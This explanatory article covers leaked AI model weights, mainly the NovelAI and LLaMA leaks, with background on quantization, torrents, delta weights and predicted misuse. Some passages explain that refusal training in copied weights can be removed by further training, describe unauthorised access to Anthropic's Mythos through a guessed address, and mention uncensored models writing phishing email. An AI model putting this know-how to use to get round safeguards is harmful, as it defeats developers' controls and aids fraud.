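# Leaked AI model weights and the hobbyist networks that spread them

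## What model weights are and how a copied file becomes usable

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, stored in computer files. Anyone with a copy of these files and a machine with enough memory can run the model. A weight leak is the publication of such files without the developer's permission. The two best-known cases are LLaMA, a family of Meta models that appeared as a torrent in March 2023, and Miqu, a model by the French company Mistral that hobbyists came to know by that name in January 2024. In its study of how AI companies could protect their weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that ranked among the best of their day, citing press reports on LLaMA and Mistral.

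### Why the files are enough

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The program that runs the model turns the tokens of the prompt into lists of numbers and multiplies those lists by tables of weights, layer after layer, until it has a score for every token that could come next. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The architecture specifies the number of layers, the size of the tables and the order of the calculations. The weights are the numbers in the tables. Engineers also call them parameters, and a "7B" model has about 7 billion.

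No step of the loop requires contact with the developer. llama.cpp's *quantize*, a documentation page for a free program that runs models on home computers, lists the files Meta distributes for the 8-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3.1. The whole model consists of four large files of weights and a handful of small files containing the architecture's settings and the rules for splitting text into tokens.

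Producing the weights is the expensive part. RAND cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run the model, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Even when the developer has not published the architecture, secrecy is a weak defence, because an engineer can remember the design and an outsider might work it out from the structure of the weights.

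### What stays behind on the server

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen prompts and answers with separate filters, require an account, log what people ask, ban a user, or withdraw the model from everyone at once. These controls are software on the company's machines, not part of the weight files, so they don't restrict someone who has copied the weights. RAND considers it eminently feasible for an attacker who has the weights to abuse a model "without restrictions or monitoring."

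Developers train their chat models to refuse certain requests. This is one safeguard that is copied with the files, because the training changes the weights themselves, so the copy at first refuses what the original refused. But whoever has the files can gradually remove the refusals with a fairly small amount of further training on chosen examples. The developer cannot see this happening or send a correction. If the leaked model dates from before the refusal training, it never had this safeguard.

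### How large the files are, and how hobbyists shrink them

The size of a weight file follows from a simple rule:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

The rule divides by 8 because a byte has 8 bits. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, so 7 billion parameters take 14 billion bytes, or 14 GB. At 4 bits each, the same model takes about 3.5 GB. The program normally has to load the whole file into memory, so the rule also gives a rough idea of who can run a model. Many laptops don't have enough memory for a 14 GB file, but most can load one of 3.5 GB.

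Quantization shrinks a model's file by storing each weight with fewer bits. Each weight is rounded to one of a small set of values, so the numbers become less exact. GGUF is a file format that holds the weights, quantized or not, together with the information a program needs to load them. The program llama.cpp loads GGUF files and runs the model on an ordinary processor or a graphics card, and it comes with a tool that does the quantizing. Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp and released it in March 2023. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, quotes the original notes, which gave the aim as running a model at 4 bits on a MacBook and said, "This was hacked in an evening".

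Real files are somewhat larger than the rule suggests because a nominal 4-bit file also stores scaling numbers for small groups of weights and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. One popular 4-bit setting averages about 4.9 bits per weight, according to llama.cpp's figures. At that setting, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes 4.9 GB, the 70-billion version 43.1 GB and the 405-billion version 249.1 GB. The first runs on a laptop, the second needs a well-equipped hobbyist's machine, and almost no home computer can run the third. RAND estimated in 2024 that the largest models already took terabytes of storage. A leak of one of those would still be irreversible, but far fewer people could use it right away.

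*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) measured how much quality a model loses when its weights are rounded. Kurt quantized the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in thirteen ways and tested each version and the 16-bit original on five benchmarks, covering school mathematics, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following. The original averaged 69.47 points out of 100. The two best 4-bit versions averaged 69.17 and 69.15, in files about 70 per cent smaller. The smallest 3-bit version averaged 65.49, with the largest drop in mathematics, from 77.63 to 68.31. Two of the 5-bit versions scored slightly higher than the original, but Kurt cautions that gaps that small can be noise. The 4-bit versions also ran faster. On Kurt's test server, without a graphics card, the better ones produced around 5 tokens a second, compared with 2.8 for the original.

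These results are for one small model, and others may lose more or less quality. Still, they explain why a leaker doesn't need to publish the full 16-bit files. A quantized copy a third of the size is faster to upload, more people can run it, and it works nearly as well. Miqu leaked in this form.

### Where the files pass

Hugging Face is the largest site for sharing AI models. Companies publish their official releases there, and anyone with a free account can upload models too. Llama.cpp, one of the hobbyists' tools, can download a model from the site and start it with a single command. Users can also quantize a model on the site without installing anything. In February 2026 the team behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face. A file on the site is easy to find and use, but one company controls the site, and a developer can send that company a takedown notice.

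Much of the discussion happens elsewhere, on 4chan, Reddit and Discord. 4chan is an imageboard, a forum of short-lived threads where people post without accounts. Its technology board has a running thread on local models, which people run on their own computers, and users start a new thread when the old one fills up. r/LocalLLaMA, named after Meta's model, is a Reddit forum for the same hobby. Its users have accounts with a visible history and its posts stay up, so it is a better place to publish test results and argue over them. Discord is a chat service divided into communities called servers, many of them invitation-only. None of these sites accepts attachments anywhere near the size of a weight file. People use them to post links, first impressions and evidence for or against a file being what the uploader claims.

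The links may lead to Hugging Face or to a torrent. A torrent has no central store, so a developer has no host to contact. People downloading a file send each other the parts they already have, and the file stays available after the original uploader disconnects as long as the remaining computers hold every part between them.

Strangers can cooperate in this way because of hashes. A hash is a short code that a fixed formula computes from a piece of data, and any change to the data changes the code. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) describes how the system uses them. The uploader's software cuts the file into pieces of equal length, commonly 256 kilobytes, and computes a hash for each. The list of these hashes, with the file's name and size, goes into a small description of the torrent. A hash of that description identifies the torrent as a whole. When two computers connect,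 each sends this hash, and they disconnect if the two do not match. When a piece arrives, the downloader's software checks it against the list before offering it to anyone else.

Everyone who completes the same torrent therefore has a bit-for-bit identical file. If a participant sends an altered piece, the others reject it, and anyone who alters the file and shares the new version creates a different torrent with a different identifying hash. (The original protocol uses a hash function called SHA-1, for which researchers have since constructed two different files with the same hash. A forger has to prepare both files in advance, however, and a newer version of the protocol uses a stronger function.) *Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files* (Hazel and Norberg, 2008) describes how software can fetch the torrent's description from other participants, so a newcomer can join with a "magnet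 link" that contains little more than the hash and fits easily into a forum post.

A torrent's hash lets two hobbyists testing a supposed leak confirm that they have the same file, so they can compare results. It doesn't show who made the file, because the uploader's software computes it from whatever the uploader supplies, whether that is a stolen model, a renamed copy of a free one, or random numbers. The file name is no better as evidence; Cohen's specification calls it "purely advisory". A hash can establish a file's origin only if the developer, or someone else with a known genuine copy, has made the matching hash or file available.

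An unexplained torrent can be an official release rather than a leak. On 8 December 2023 Mistral posted a link to an 87 GB torrent with no comment. Willison writes in *Mixtral of experts* that it contained a new model the company was giving away, and that the full announcement followed three days later. He calls this "a neat marketing trick" that Mistral had used before. So when a torrent of unknown origin appeared with a Mistral-like model inside, it was reasonable to guess that Mistral had released it.

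### What does not count as a weight leak

News reports use "leak" for several other events, and the difference decides what the public can do afterwards.

Source code is the text of the programs with which a company trains its models or serves them to customers. A leak can embarrass the company, help competitors and expose security holes, and it may also reveal the model's architecture. But nobody can run the model without its weights, and whoever has the code would still have to find the data and pay for the training to produce them. Leaked documents are even less help in running a model. Early in 2026 a security lapse at the US company Anthropic left details of an unannounced model, Mythos, in a database that anyone could open. The magazine Fortune broke the news of the model's existence, but the leaked details did not allow readers to use it.

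Unauthorised use of a model that never leaves its owner's servers, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos, is the case most easily mistaken for a weight leak. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work, because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks later Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's story, reports that the group met in a private Discord channel devoted to unreleased AI models. The group had apparently guessed the web address of Mythos from the pattern Anthropic used for other models, and a person working for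 one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the guess drew on information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training.

The headline on that last article describes the group as leaking the model, but nothing in the article supports that. The group had gained access to a running service, which let its members send prompts and receive answers. The screenshots and live demonstration they gave Bloomberg prove only that. Anthropic said that it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that vendor. The published accounts all go back to Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on one unnamed person and on documents, so the details of how the group got in are less certain than the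 fact that it did.

Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a security executive, David Lindner, who thought such an incident was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. His point is fair for accounts and passwords but applies much less to weights, because a company can let thousands of people use a model while very few can read the files. RAND makes the same observation when it recommends interfaces that let staff work with a model but make the weights hard to copy. An owner who discovers an intruder on a hosted service can change the address, cancel the contractor's credentials and check the logs to see what the intruder asked. Once the weights are on a torrent, the owner can do none of those things to the copies.

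## The NovelAI theft of October 2022

Five months before the LLaMA torrent, an intruder stole the weights of a commercial image generator from NovelAI, a US service run by Anlatan. NovelAI had sold AI-assisted story writing by subscription since 2021 and added the image generator on 3 October 2022. Its engineers had built the generator by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model anyone could download, on anime-style drawings. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) gives the subscription price as $10 to $25 a month.

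The launch drew intense interest, especially in Japan. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, reports that the company had to pause the service for emergency maintenance when its infrastructure became overloaded. Many artists were angry because NovelAI had trained the model on pictures from Danbooru, a site where users repost drawings, often without the artists' consent.

### What the intruder took

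On 6 October, three days after the launch, Anlatan announced on NovelAI's Twitter account that someone had hacked its repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and that source code had leaked. The torrent that followed also contained weights. Zhang and colleagues describe the stolen material as the model and its training code. Anlatan (2022) later confirmed this in a takedown notice to GitHub, where it accused a user of distributing "our model and development code". The company swore under penalty of perjury that the notice was accurate.

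*NovelAI Tutorial* (aiamiauthor, 2022), a hobbyist's guide from the same weeks, gives a fuller inventory. It describes two versions of the image model, a "full" one that could draw sexual images and a "curated" one meant to be safe for work. The leak also included smaller companion files that the service used to adjust and finish its pictures.

How the intruder reached the weights is less certain. NovelAI named GitHub, but GitHub doesn't normally accept files nearly as large as a model of several gigabytes, so the weights may have come from somewhere else. stopleakedmodel (2023), a pseudonymous campaigner against the leaked files, wrote in the title of a Hugging Face thread that the intruder had also entered "secondary" repositories. That would explain how the intruder got the weights, but the claim is second-hand. The Japanese site ASCII.jp wrote in December 2022 that the method was still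 unknown. It also dated the leak to 8 October, two days after NovelAI's announcement. Hobbyists were already running the model on the 8th, so the files were public by then.

### The Asuka test

The torrent's hash could not tell hobbyists whether the files were really NovelAI's. They settled that question by trying to reproduce a picture.

An image generator like this one starts from random-looking noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. One part, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers. A second part uses those numbers to work out what to remove at each step, and a third turns the result into pixels. The program computes the starting noise from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same noise. The same weights, with the same prompt, seed and settings, should therefore produce the same picture.

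On 8 October an anonymous imageboard user posted a prompt for Asuka Langley, a character from the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, sitting cross-legged on a chair. The post included the seed and settings used on NovelAI's service. Others then tried to reproduce the picture with the leaked files, a check that hobbyists came to call the "Hello Asuka" test. aiamiauthor collected the attempts, and according to the entry for 9 October, the full model was by then working with the simplest sampler (the formula for removing noise at each step).

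Many of the early failures came from things the service did without showing the user. With one option on, NovelAI put the words "masterpiece, best quality" in front of the customer's prompt. The Asuka prompt already began with "masterpiece", so on a home computer the user had to type the word twice. NovelAI also had preset lists of things to avoid, such as bad anatomy and missing fingers, and a local user had to copy the right list. The hobbyists' software treated brackets as a command to emphasise a word, so users had to put a backslash in front of each bracket.

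Matching NovelAI's images also required the right setting for the text encoder. Stable Diffusion normally uses the output of the encoder's last layer, but NovelAI used the layer before it. In a technical post that October, NovelAI explained that using the last layer made it harder for the model to separate concepts. Given the prompt "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress", the model tended, until a certain point in training, to spread the red to the character's hair and eyes. Hobbyists' software called the setting "CLIP skip", after the encoder's name.

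Another mismatch came from a sampler called "Euler a", which adds fresh noise at every step. NovelAI computed that noise from the seed plus a fixed number, so the hobbyists' pictures did not match until their software could add the same number. Even then, different models of graphics card gave slightly different results. The curated model never got beyond a partial match in aiamiauthor's notes.

A close match is strong evidence that the weights are the ones on the company's servers. The Asuka picture has 262,144 pixels, and a different model would have practically no chance of producing the same composition from the same noise. A forger couldn't prepare for the test either, because any subscriber could make a new reference picture with a new prompt and seed. But a match for the full model is not evidence about the curated one, or about how the uploader got the files. A failed match is much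 weaker evidence, since one wrong setting is enough to cause it. The test is also weaker for a derivative model, because its changed weights produce at best a similar picture, and whether that counts as a match is a matter of judgement.

### Support in AUTOMATIC1111, and the dispute over code

Many hobbyists ran Stable Diffusion through a free web interface written by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. On 8 October, users had to edit that program by hand, with patches they passed around, to make the leaked model behave as it did on NovelAI's servers. aiamiauthor soon told readers not to edit the program's files because it was no longer necessary. The interface could now load NovelAI's hypernetworks, small add-on networks that alter the model's pictures, and it had gained the option that made the "Euler a" sampler match NovelAI's.

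A dispute followed over whether this support contained code copied from NovelAI's leaked source. aiamiauthor describes two of the early patches as "mod code by community, OSS license", meaning that hobbyists wrote them and released them as open source. This is the hobbyists' own account, and it covers only the patches, not the code that replaced them in the interface, so it can't settle the dispute. A programmer can reproduce what a program does without copying its code, and NovelAI itself described some of its methods in public that month. But the leaked source was also available to copy, so the appearance of working support within days fits either explanation. Settling the question would require a line-by-line comparison of the two programs, along with the dates of the changes and any older code that both had borrowed.

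Anlatan accused a different project of copying its code. In a notice to GitHub, the company said that a folder in one user's repository contained its server software, called hydra, "copy and pasted" from a private repository.

### Anything V3 and the merges

Hobbyists also began mixing the leaked weights into other models. Models trained from the same version of Stable Diffusion have the same architecture, so each number in one has a counterpart in the other. The simplest merge averages every pair:

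merged weight = (1 − *a*) × weight in model A + *a* × weight in model B

The hobbyist chooses *a*, a number between 0 and 1. At 0.3, the new model is 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B. A home computer can do the merge without any training, and the result can go into another merge the next day. The averaged numbers include no record of the models they came from, so unless each author keeps a list, that information is soon lost.

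Anything V3, a popular anime model, is the best-known model suspected of containing leaked NovelAI weights. An anonymous user made the accusation in a Hugging Face thread titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"). The user offered comparison pictures from the Asuka test, a link to what the thread called a confession by the model's publisher, and two complaints that Anlatan had sent to Google on 12 November 2022. The complaints are the weakest evidence because they concern notebooks on Colab, a Google service for running code, that distributed "leaked checkpoint" files, and neither mentions Anything V3. Other users called the thread spam and pointed out that Anlatan had sent no notice about the model. One asked whether NovelAI hadn't stolen art itself. A confession would be good evidence, but the thread links to it without quoting what the publisher admitted.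 The pictures suggest that the model is related to the leak, but they don't show how much of the leak it contains or how it got there.

A model's author may not know whether it contains leaked weights. In another Hugging Face thread, *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base...*, a user wanted to avoid accidentally building on stolen weights. The author replied that the leaked model was not the base but might have been included through other models in the merge: "Can't confirm it because I forgot which models I merged it with." The author said the next version would use only models outside the "leaked" category, but was in no hurry to make it because remaking the model would be expensive.

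Other accusations have even less evidence to support them. In the thread *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*, ryuuusyutumodelleaked cited the same complaint to Google against a different popular merge. The site now hides the comment, and the thread is closed.

Hobbyists often say that most anime models of that generation descend from NovelAI's. This is plausible, because the leaked model appeared early and was easy to merge, but these threads don't establish it. A later model could work best with NovelAI's CLIP setting without descending from NovelAI's model, because NovelAI had published the technique and anyone could train a model that way.

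### The effect on a Chinese art market

Zhang and colleagues used the leak to study what happens to artists when a good image generator suddenly becomes free. They argue that image generators had barely reached China before October 2022 because there was no domestic provider, and policy, language and payment barriers kept people off foreign services. The leaked model and tutorials for it then spread quickly on Chinese social media.

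Their data cover 197,068 orders placed between January 2022 and February 2023 on Mihuashi, a site where customers commission drawings. They compared *tachie*, full-body drawings of anime characters, with wallpapers, which they thought the leaked model was unlikely to affect. They estimated the effect as the change in the tachie market minus the change in the wallpaper market.

They report that the average price fell by 64 per cent, while orders rose by 121 per cent and revenue by 56 per cent. These figures can't all be right. Revenue is price times orders, and 0.36 × 2.21 is about 0.8, so revenue would have fallen by about 20 per cent. The error comes from reading changes in logarithms as percentages, which works only when the changes are small. Converted properly, the estimates are a fall of about 47 per cent in the average price and rises of about 235 per cent in orders and 76 per cent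 in revenue.

Most of the growth came from cheap personal commissions. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97 per cent of the orders completed after it, so newcomers with a copy of the model did not take over the market. Because the comparison covers only two categories, anything else that raised demand for character drawings that autumn would look like an effect of the leak. Chinese customers may, for example, have discovered other image generators at the same time.

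### NovelAI's response and its own release

In the months after the theft, Anlatan tried to take down the pages that led people to the files. It complained to Google twice about the Colab notebooks. On 30 November 2022 it asked GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the leaked software, along with 23 forks (copies under other users' accounts), though removing them would not stop the torrent. The company had caught the repository's owner once before. Sixteen of the forks had "NovelAI" in their names while the original had "ImageAI", so the owner had apparently renamed it after others copied it.

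About two years after the theft, NovelAI gave the old model away. Its Hugging Face model card for Diffusion Anime V1 (Full) describes it as "our oldest anime model" and says the weights are available "for research and personal use". A hobbyist guide, *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, identifies V1 as the generation that leaked. The model was up by about September 2024, although the release is sometimes dated to 2025. A copy of the discussion page for *nai-anime-v1-full* saved in April 2025 shows a thread opened seven months earlier. NovelAI also published the weights of V1's successor, V2.

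By then the company had little to lose, because it had released V3, built on a newer version of Stable Diffusion, in November 2023. The latest model listed in NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* is V5, an original design that the company trained itself.

Two licences apply to V1. The CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence allows use and sharing of the model but forbids a list of harmful uses. Under the Creative Commons BY-NC-SA 4.0 licence, users must give credit, commercial use is forbidden, and anyone who shares a modified version must use the same terms. A paid image service built on V1 would therefore need NovelAI's permission.

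The release also gave hobbyists a reference copy from the developer, which they had lacked in 2022. The copy leaves out the text encoder, which users can take from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so its hash won't match that of a complete leaked checkpoint. But anyone can now compare a suspected derivative's weights with NovelAI's own, which is a far better test of provenance than comparing images of Asuka on a chair.

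## The LLaMA torrent of March 2023

Meta's LLaMA probably leaked through someone Meta had allowed to download it, whereas NovelAI had lost its weights to an intruder. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, meant for researchers who couldn't afford to train their own. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered the weights under a noncommercial licence. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply, and Meta would grant access "on a case-by-case basis".

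Meta's GitHub page, *LLaMA*, directed applicants to an online form. When Meta approved a request, it emailed the applicant a signed web address, which had permission to download built into it. The applicant pasted the address into a short download script and ran it.

The files were worth having. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tests, DeepMind's Chinchilla on 19 and Google's PaLM on 18. None of the other three models was available to download.

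### From 4chan to Hugging Face

A torrent appeared on 4chan about a week after the announcement. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates it to Friday, 3 March, as does CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it on Thursday evening, Indian time. Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was still Thursday in the United States at that hour. The magazine adds that the poster used the name "llamanon" and posted in a technology board thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play.

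On 3 March a GitHub user opened a pull request, a proposed change that a project's owners can accept or refuse, to add the torrent link to the official instructions on Meta's LLaMA page. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". The user put the link beside the one to Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the approval process. A second pull request, a day later, offered links to copies on Hugging Face.

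Visitors can read a pull request even if the owner hasn't accepted it, so the joke also directed people to the leak. A commenter on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* pointed out that the request had been open for days and wondered whether the leak was a publicity stunt. Slow moderation would explain the delay just as well, and Meta's next step doesn't fit a stunt.

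On 6 March Meta began asking Hugging Face to take copies down. The site's staff posted the complaint in a public thread, *Legal issue(s)*, and invited Meta and the uploader to reply there. The uploader answered that the repository was "merely a dataset dump" not intended to infringe, then told the staff where to find two other copies. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* attributes the notice to GitHub, but the wording is that of the Hugging Face thread, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had publicised the notice. He also warned users not to upload LLaMA's weights.

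The file list of one copy of the 65-billion-parameter model was still on Hugging Face about two years after the upload. Accounts of the leak often say that Hugging Face complied with Meta's requests, but if it did, the removal was incomplete. The uploader had filed the copy as a dataset and given it an open licence, which only Meta could have granted. Its eight weight files are 16.3 GB each, or 130.4 GB in total, as expected for 65.2 billion weights at 16 bits each.

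### Presser's download script

Many people got LLaMA through a script by Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, rather than through the torrent. Presser described the script's origin in an interview with The Verge on 6 March and published the transcript under his username, shawwn. He had started with the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the partly downloaded files and found the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, which still worked. Meta's server sent him the files at 220 MB a second. At that speed, all four models, about 236 GB at 16 bits per weight, take around 18 minutes to download.

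Presser told everyone, and Meta switched the link off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and pointed his script there instead. His announcement on Twitter had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview. He had no count of downloads but assumed that thousands of people had gotten the model this way.

The script was therefore a second route to the files but not an independent leak, since Presser would have had no link without the torrent. It mattered because it was much faster. It also gave Meta a target for a complaint. On 20 March the company sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) about the script, which GitHub applied to a network of 403 repositories. Meta could close its own link and have the script removed, but people who had already downloaded the weights still had them.

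The link is also the best evidence of how LLaMA leaked. Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant rather than a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by looking up the link in its records. Meta instructed recipients to paste their link into the download script, so the leaker may have shared the whole folder with the edited script still in it. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the identifying code was in the leaked model, but according to Presser it was in a file next to the weights.

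### Why checking was easy

The leaked LLaMA files were much easier to verify than NovelAI's, which hobbyists could compare only with the pictures on the company's service. Meta had publicly described its models, so people knew how many there should be, how large they were and roughly how well they should score. Many researchers also had copies directly from Meta. One engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared the leaked version with Meta's official one and told The Verge that they matched. Meta wouldn't discuss the files' authenticity with the site, but Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, acknowledged in a statement that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

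Two people could compare their copies by each computing a checksum (a hash used to check a file) and comparing the results, without exchanging the 130 GB of files. Meta's download included a list of checksums, but a forger could alter the weights and write a new list to match, so the reference checksums had to come from outside the torrent.

The contributors to llama.cpp kept a reference list of checksums for the model files. One contributor deleted it, and *Revert "Delete SHA256SUMS for now"* (sw, 2023) restored it on or shortly after 23 March. The same change removed the checksums of files that hobbyists had already converted to llama.cpp's own format, until someone could verify them. Unlike Meta's originals, a converted file could change with each version of the conversion tool, so a mismatch might only reflect a different version.

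llama.cpp's instructions told readers to request the model from Meta and check what they received. A revision titled *scripts : platform independent script to verify sha256 checksums* includes a warning that any links to model downloads "will be immediately deleted". Yet the link those instructions gave for requesting access led to the pull request on Meta's page that contained the torrent link. The checksums were just as useful to someone with a torrented copy.

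### What people built in the first month

Some early users were disappointed. Analytics India Magazine reported that even the smallest model needed close to 30 GB of graphics memory, about what 7 billion weights take at 32 bits each, and that its answers could be a "word soup". Within days, people had run this model on a single mid-range gaming card by loading its weights at lower precision. Gerganov released llama.cpp on 10 March, a week after the torrent. The next day, Willison (2023) ran the 7-billion-weight model on a MacBook Pro from a 4 GB file.

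Presser blamed the poor answers on Meta's example code. The program's *temperature* setting controls how often it picks a less likely token, and he found Meta's default of 0.8 far too high. The code also had no repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens already used, so the model kept repeating itself. After adding the missing settings, he judged LLaMA to be close to GPT-3, though this was an impression from a few hours of prompts about *Star Trek*, not a measurement. The NovelAI hobbyists had similar trouble with hidden settings. People with the right weights can easily underrate a model because they run it badly.

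LLaMA could complete text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Presser expected someone to turn it into a home version of ChatGPT within a year or so, two at most. On 13 March, a week after his interview, a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions. The team had given an OpenAI model a small set of human-written tasks and used it to generate 52,000 examples of instructions with answers. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on those examples, for less than $600 in all. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that they held back Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta. But they published the examples and the training code, so anyone with LLaMA could repeat the work.

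Alpaca would probably have existed without the leak, since Meta had invited university researchers to apply for the weights and the Stanford team didn't need a torrent. But without the leak, only approved researchers could have rebuilt it. By 18 March, Replicate's *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023) was reporting that "a ridiculous amount of stuff" had grown up around the model. Replicate, which runs AI models for customers, noted that nobody had released the weights widely, "Legitimately, at least."

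At the end of March, a group from Berkeley and other US universities announced Vicuna, a chatbot made by training the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The group wanted to release Vicuna publicly, but Meta's licence didn't let them distribute LLaMA's weights, and Vicuna's weights were mostly the same as LLaMA's.

### Publishing only the difference

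Vicuna's makers got round this by publishing *delta weights*. A delta is the difference between each weight in the new model and the corresponding weight in the original:

difference = new weight − original weight

new weight = original weight + difference

Suppose one weight in LLaMA is 0.120 and further training moves it to 0.135. The published file contains only the difference, 0.015. Someone with LLaMA can add 0.015 to 0.120 to get 0.135, and repeat this for all 13 billion weights to obtain Vicuna. Someone without LLaMA can't recover the new weight, because any starting value is possible: the same difference fits a change from −0.400 to −0.385 or from 0.700 to 0.715. The published file therefore can't run as a model on its own.

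The original LLaMA weights also have to be exact. If quantization has changed a weight from 0.120 to 0.125, adding a difference of 0.015 gives 0.140 instead of 0.135. Such errors across billions of weights produce a somewhat damaged Vicuna, and adding the differences to an unrelated model produces nonsense. This gave hobbyists another reason to check their files against a known checksum. The method also didn't save any space, because the file of differences has one entry for every weight and is as large as the model itself at the same precision.

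Stanford later released Alpaca in the same way, and another Berkeley team did the same with its chatbot, Koala. The arrangement kept these groups from distributing Meta's weights, but it did little to limit the finished chatbots to approved researchers. By April the torrent was a month old, and the addition gives the same result whether the LLaMA weights came from Meta or from 4chan.

Anyone with a complete copy of Vicuna can also recover LLaMA's weights by subtracting the published difference. Here, 0.135 − 0.015 gives LLaMA's 0.120, give or take a rounding error. Uploading a complete Vicuna was therefore close to uploading LLaMA itself.

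### The harms people predicted

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote on Twitter, in a post The Verge quoted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Others worried more about the precedent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to find a dangerous ability in it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up with the worst of both worlds: most of the public still had no easy access to LLaMA, but it was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

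The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubted that a wave of abuse would follow. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), they argued that the hard part of spam is finding the few people who will fall for the scam, not writing the messages. Some spammers even keep their messages unconvincing on purpose so that only the most gullible reply, so a model that writes better prose doesn't help them much. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they could be wrong and proposed to "defer to the evidence" now that LLaMA was out.

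Their argument is strong for bulk spam but weaker for the personalised kind that Ladish had in mind. A criminal who already knows whom to deceive, such as an accountant who can approve payments, benefits from a more convincing message. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) argues that a private individual can now train an open model on consumer hardware to imitate a particular person's writing. This shows that the method is feasible and cheap, but it doesn't show how often criminals use it.

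Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, led the US Senate subcommittee that dealt with technology. On 6 June 2023 they wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They accepted that open models help research and competition, but complained that Meta should have expected the leak, which had happened "regrettably, but predictably", and that it seemed not to have assessed the risk beforehand. They asked Meta to explain by 15 June how many researchers had received the weights, how it had vetted them, and why it hadn't kept the model on its own servers.

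Their best evidence was that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which a son begs a parent for money, while LLaMA wrote it. This was to be expected, because LLaMA had never had the training that produces refusals. The comparison shows that a fraudster could get such a note from LLaMA, but not that any fraudster had used it.

The senators cited two examples of actual misuse. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its public Alpaca demonstration after it gave false and troubling answers. Neither example shows the widespread crime that the warnings described, and the second concerns a university's own website. *Runaway LLaMA* adds a Discord chatbot that users prompted into hate speech. The chatbot's maker, a 4chan user named Alfredo Ortega, maintained that he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately. If so, Meta's approval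 process had failed to prevent the misuse even without the leak.

### What happened later

Criminals now use models that they run themselves. *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, from Cisco's security research arm, Talos, describes "uncensored" models, which answer requests that ordinary chatbots refuse, and shows one writing a phishing email. That model, Llama 2 Uncensored, is based on LLaMA's successor, which Meta gave away. The other model in Talos's examples, WhiteRabbitNeo, is also openly available.

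The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying thousands of computers that run open models. They found that hackers could commandeer such machines for spam, phishing or disinformation, according to a Reuters report carried by the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2026). The finding shows an opportunity for abuse on a large scale but doesn't establish that attacks occurred on that scale.

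People did misuse downloadable language models, as predicted, but the case against the torrent itself is much weaker. By the time of these reports, criminals could choose from better models that developers had released on purpose, and had no reason to look for a leaked one from 2023. The leak may have contributed indirectly, because Gerganov wrote llama.cpp to run LLaMA and it now runs uncensored models on home computers. But he could have written it for researchers with authorised copies, and Meta's later releases would have created demand for it anyway.

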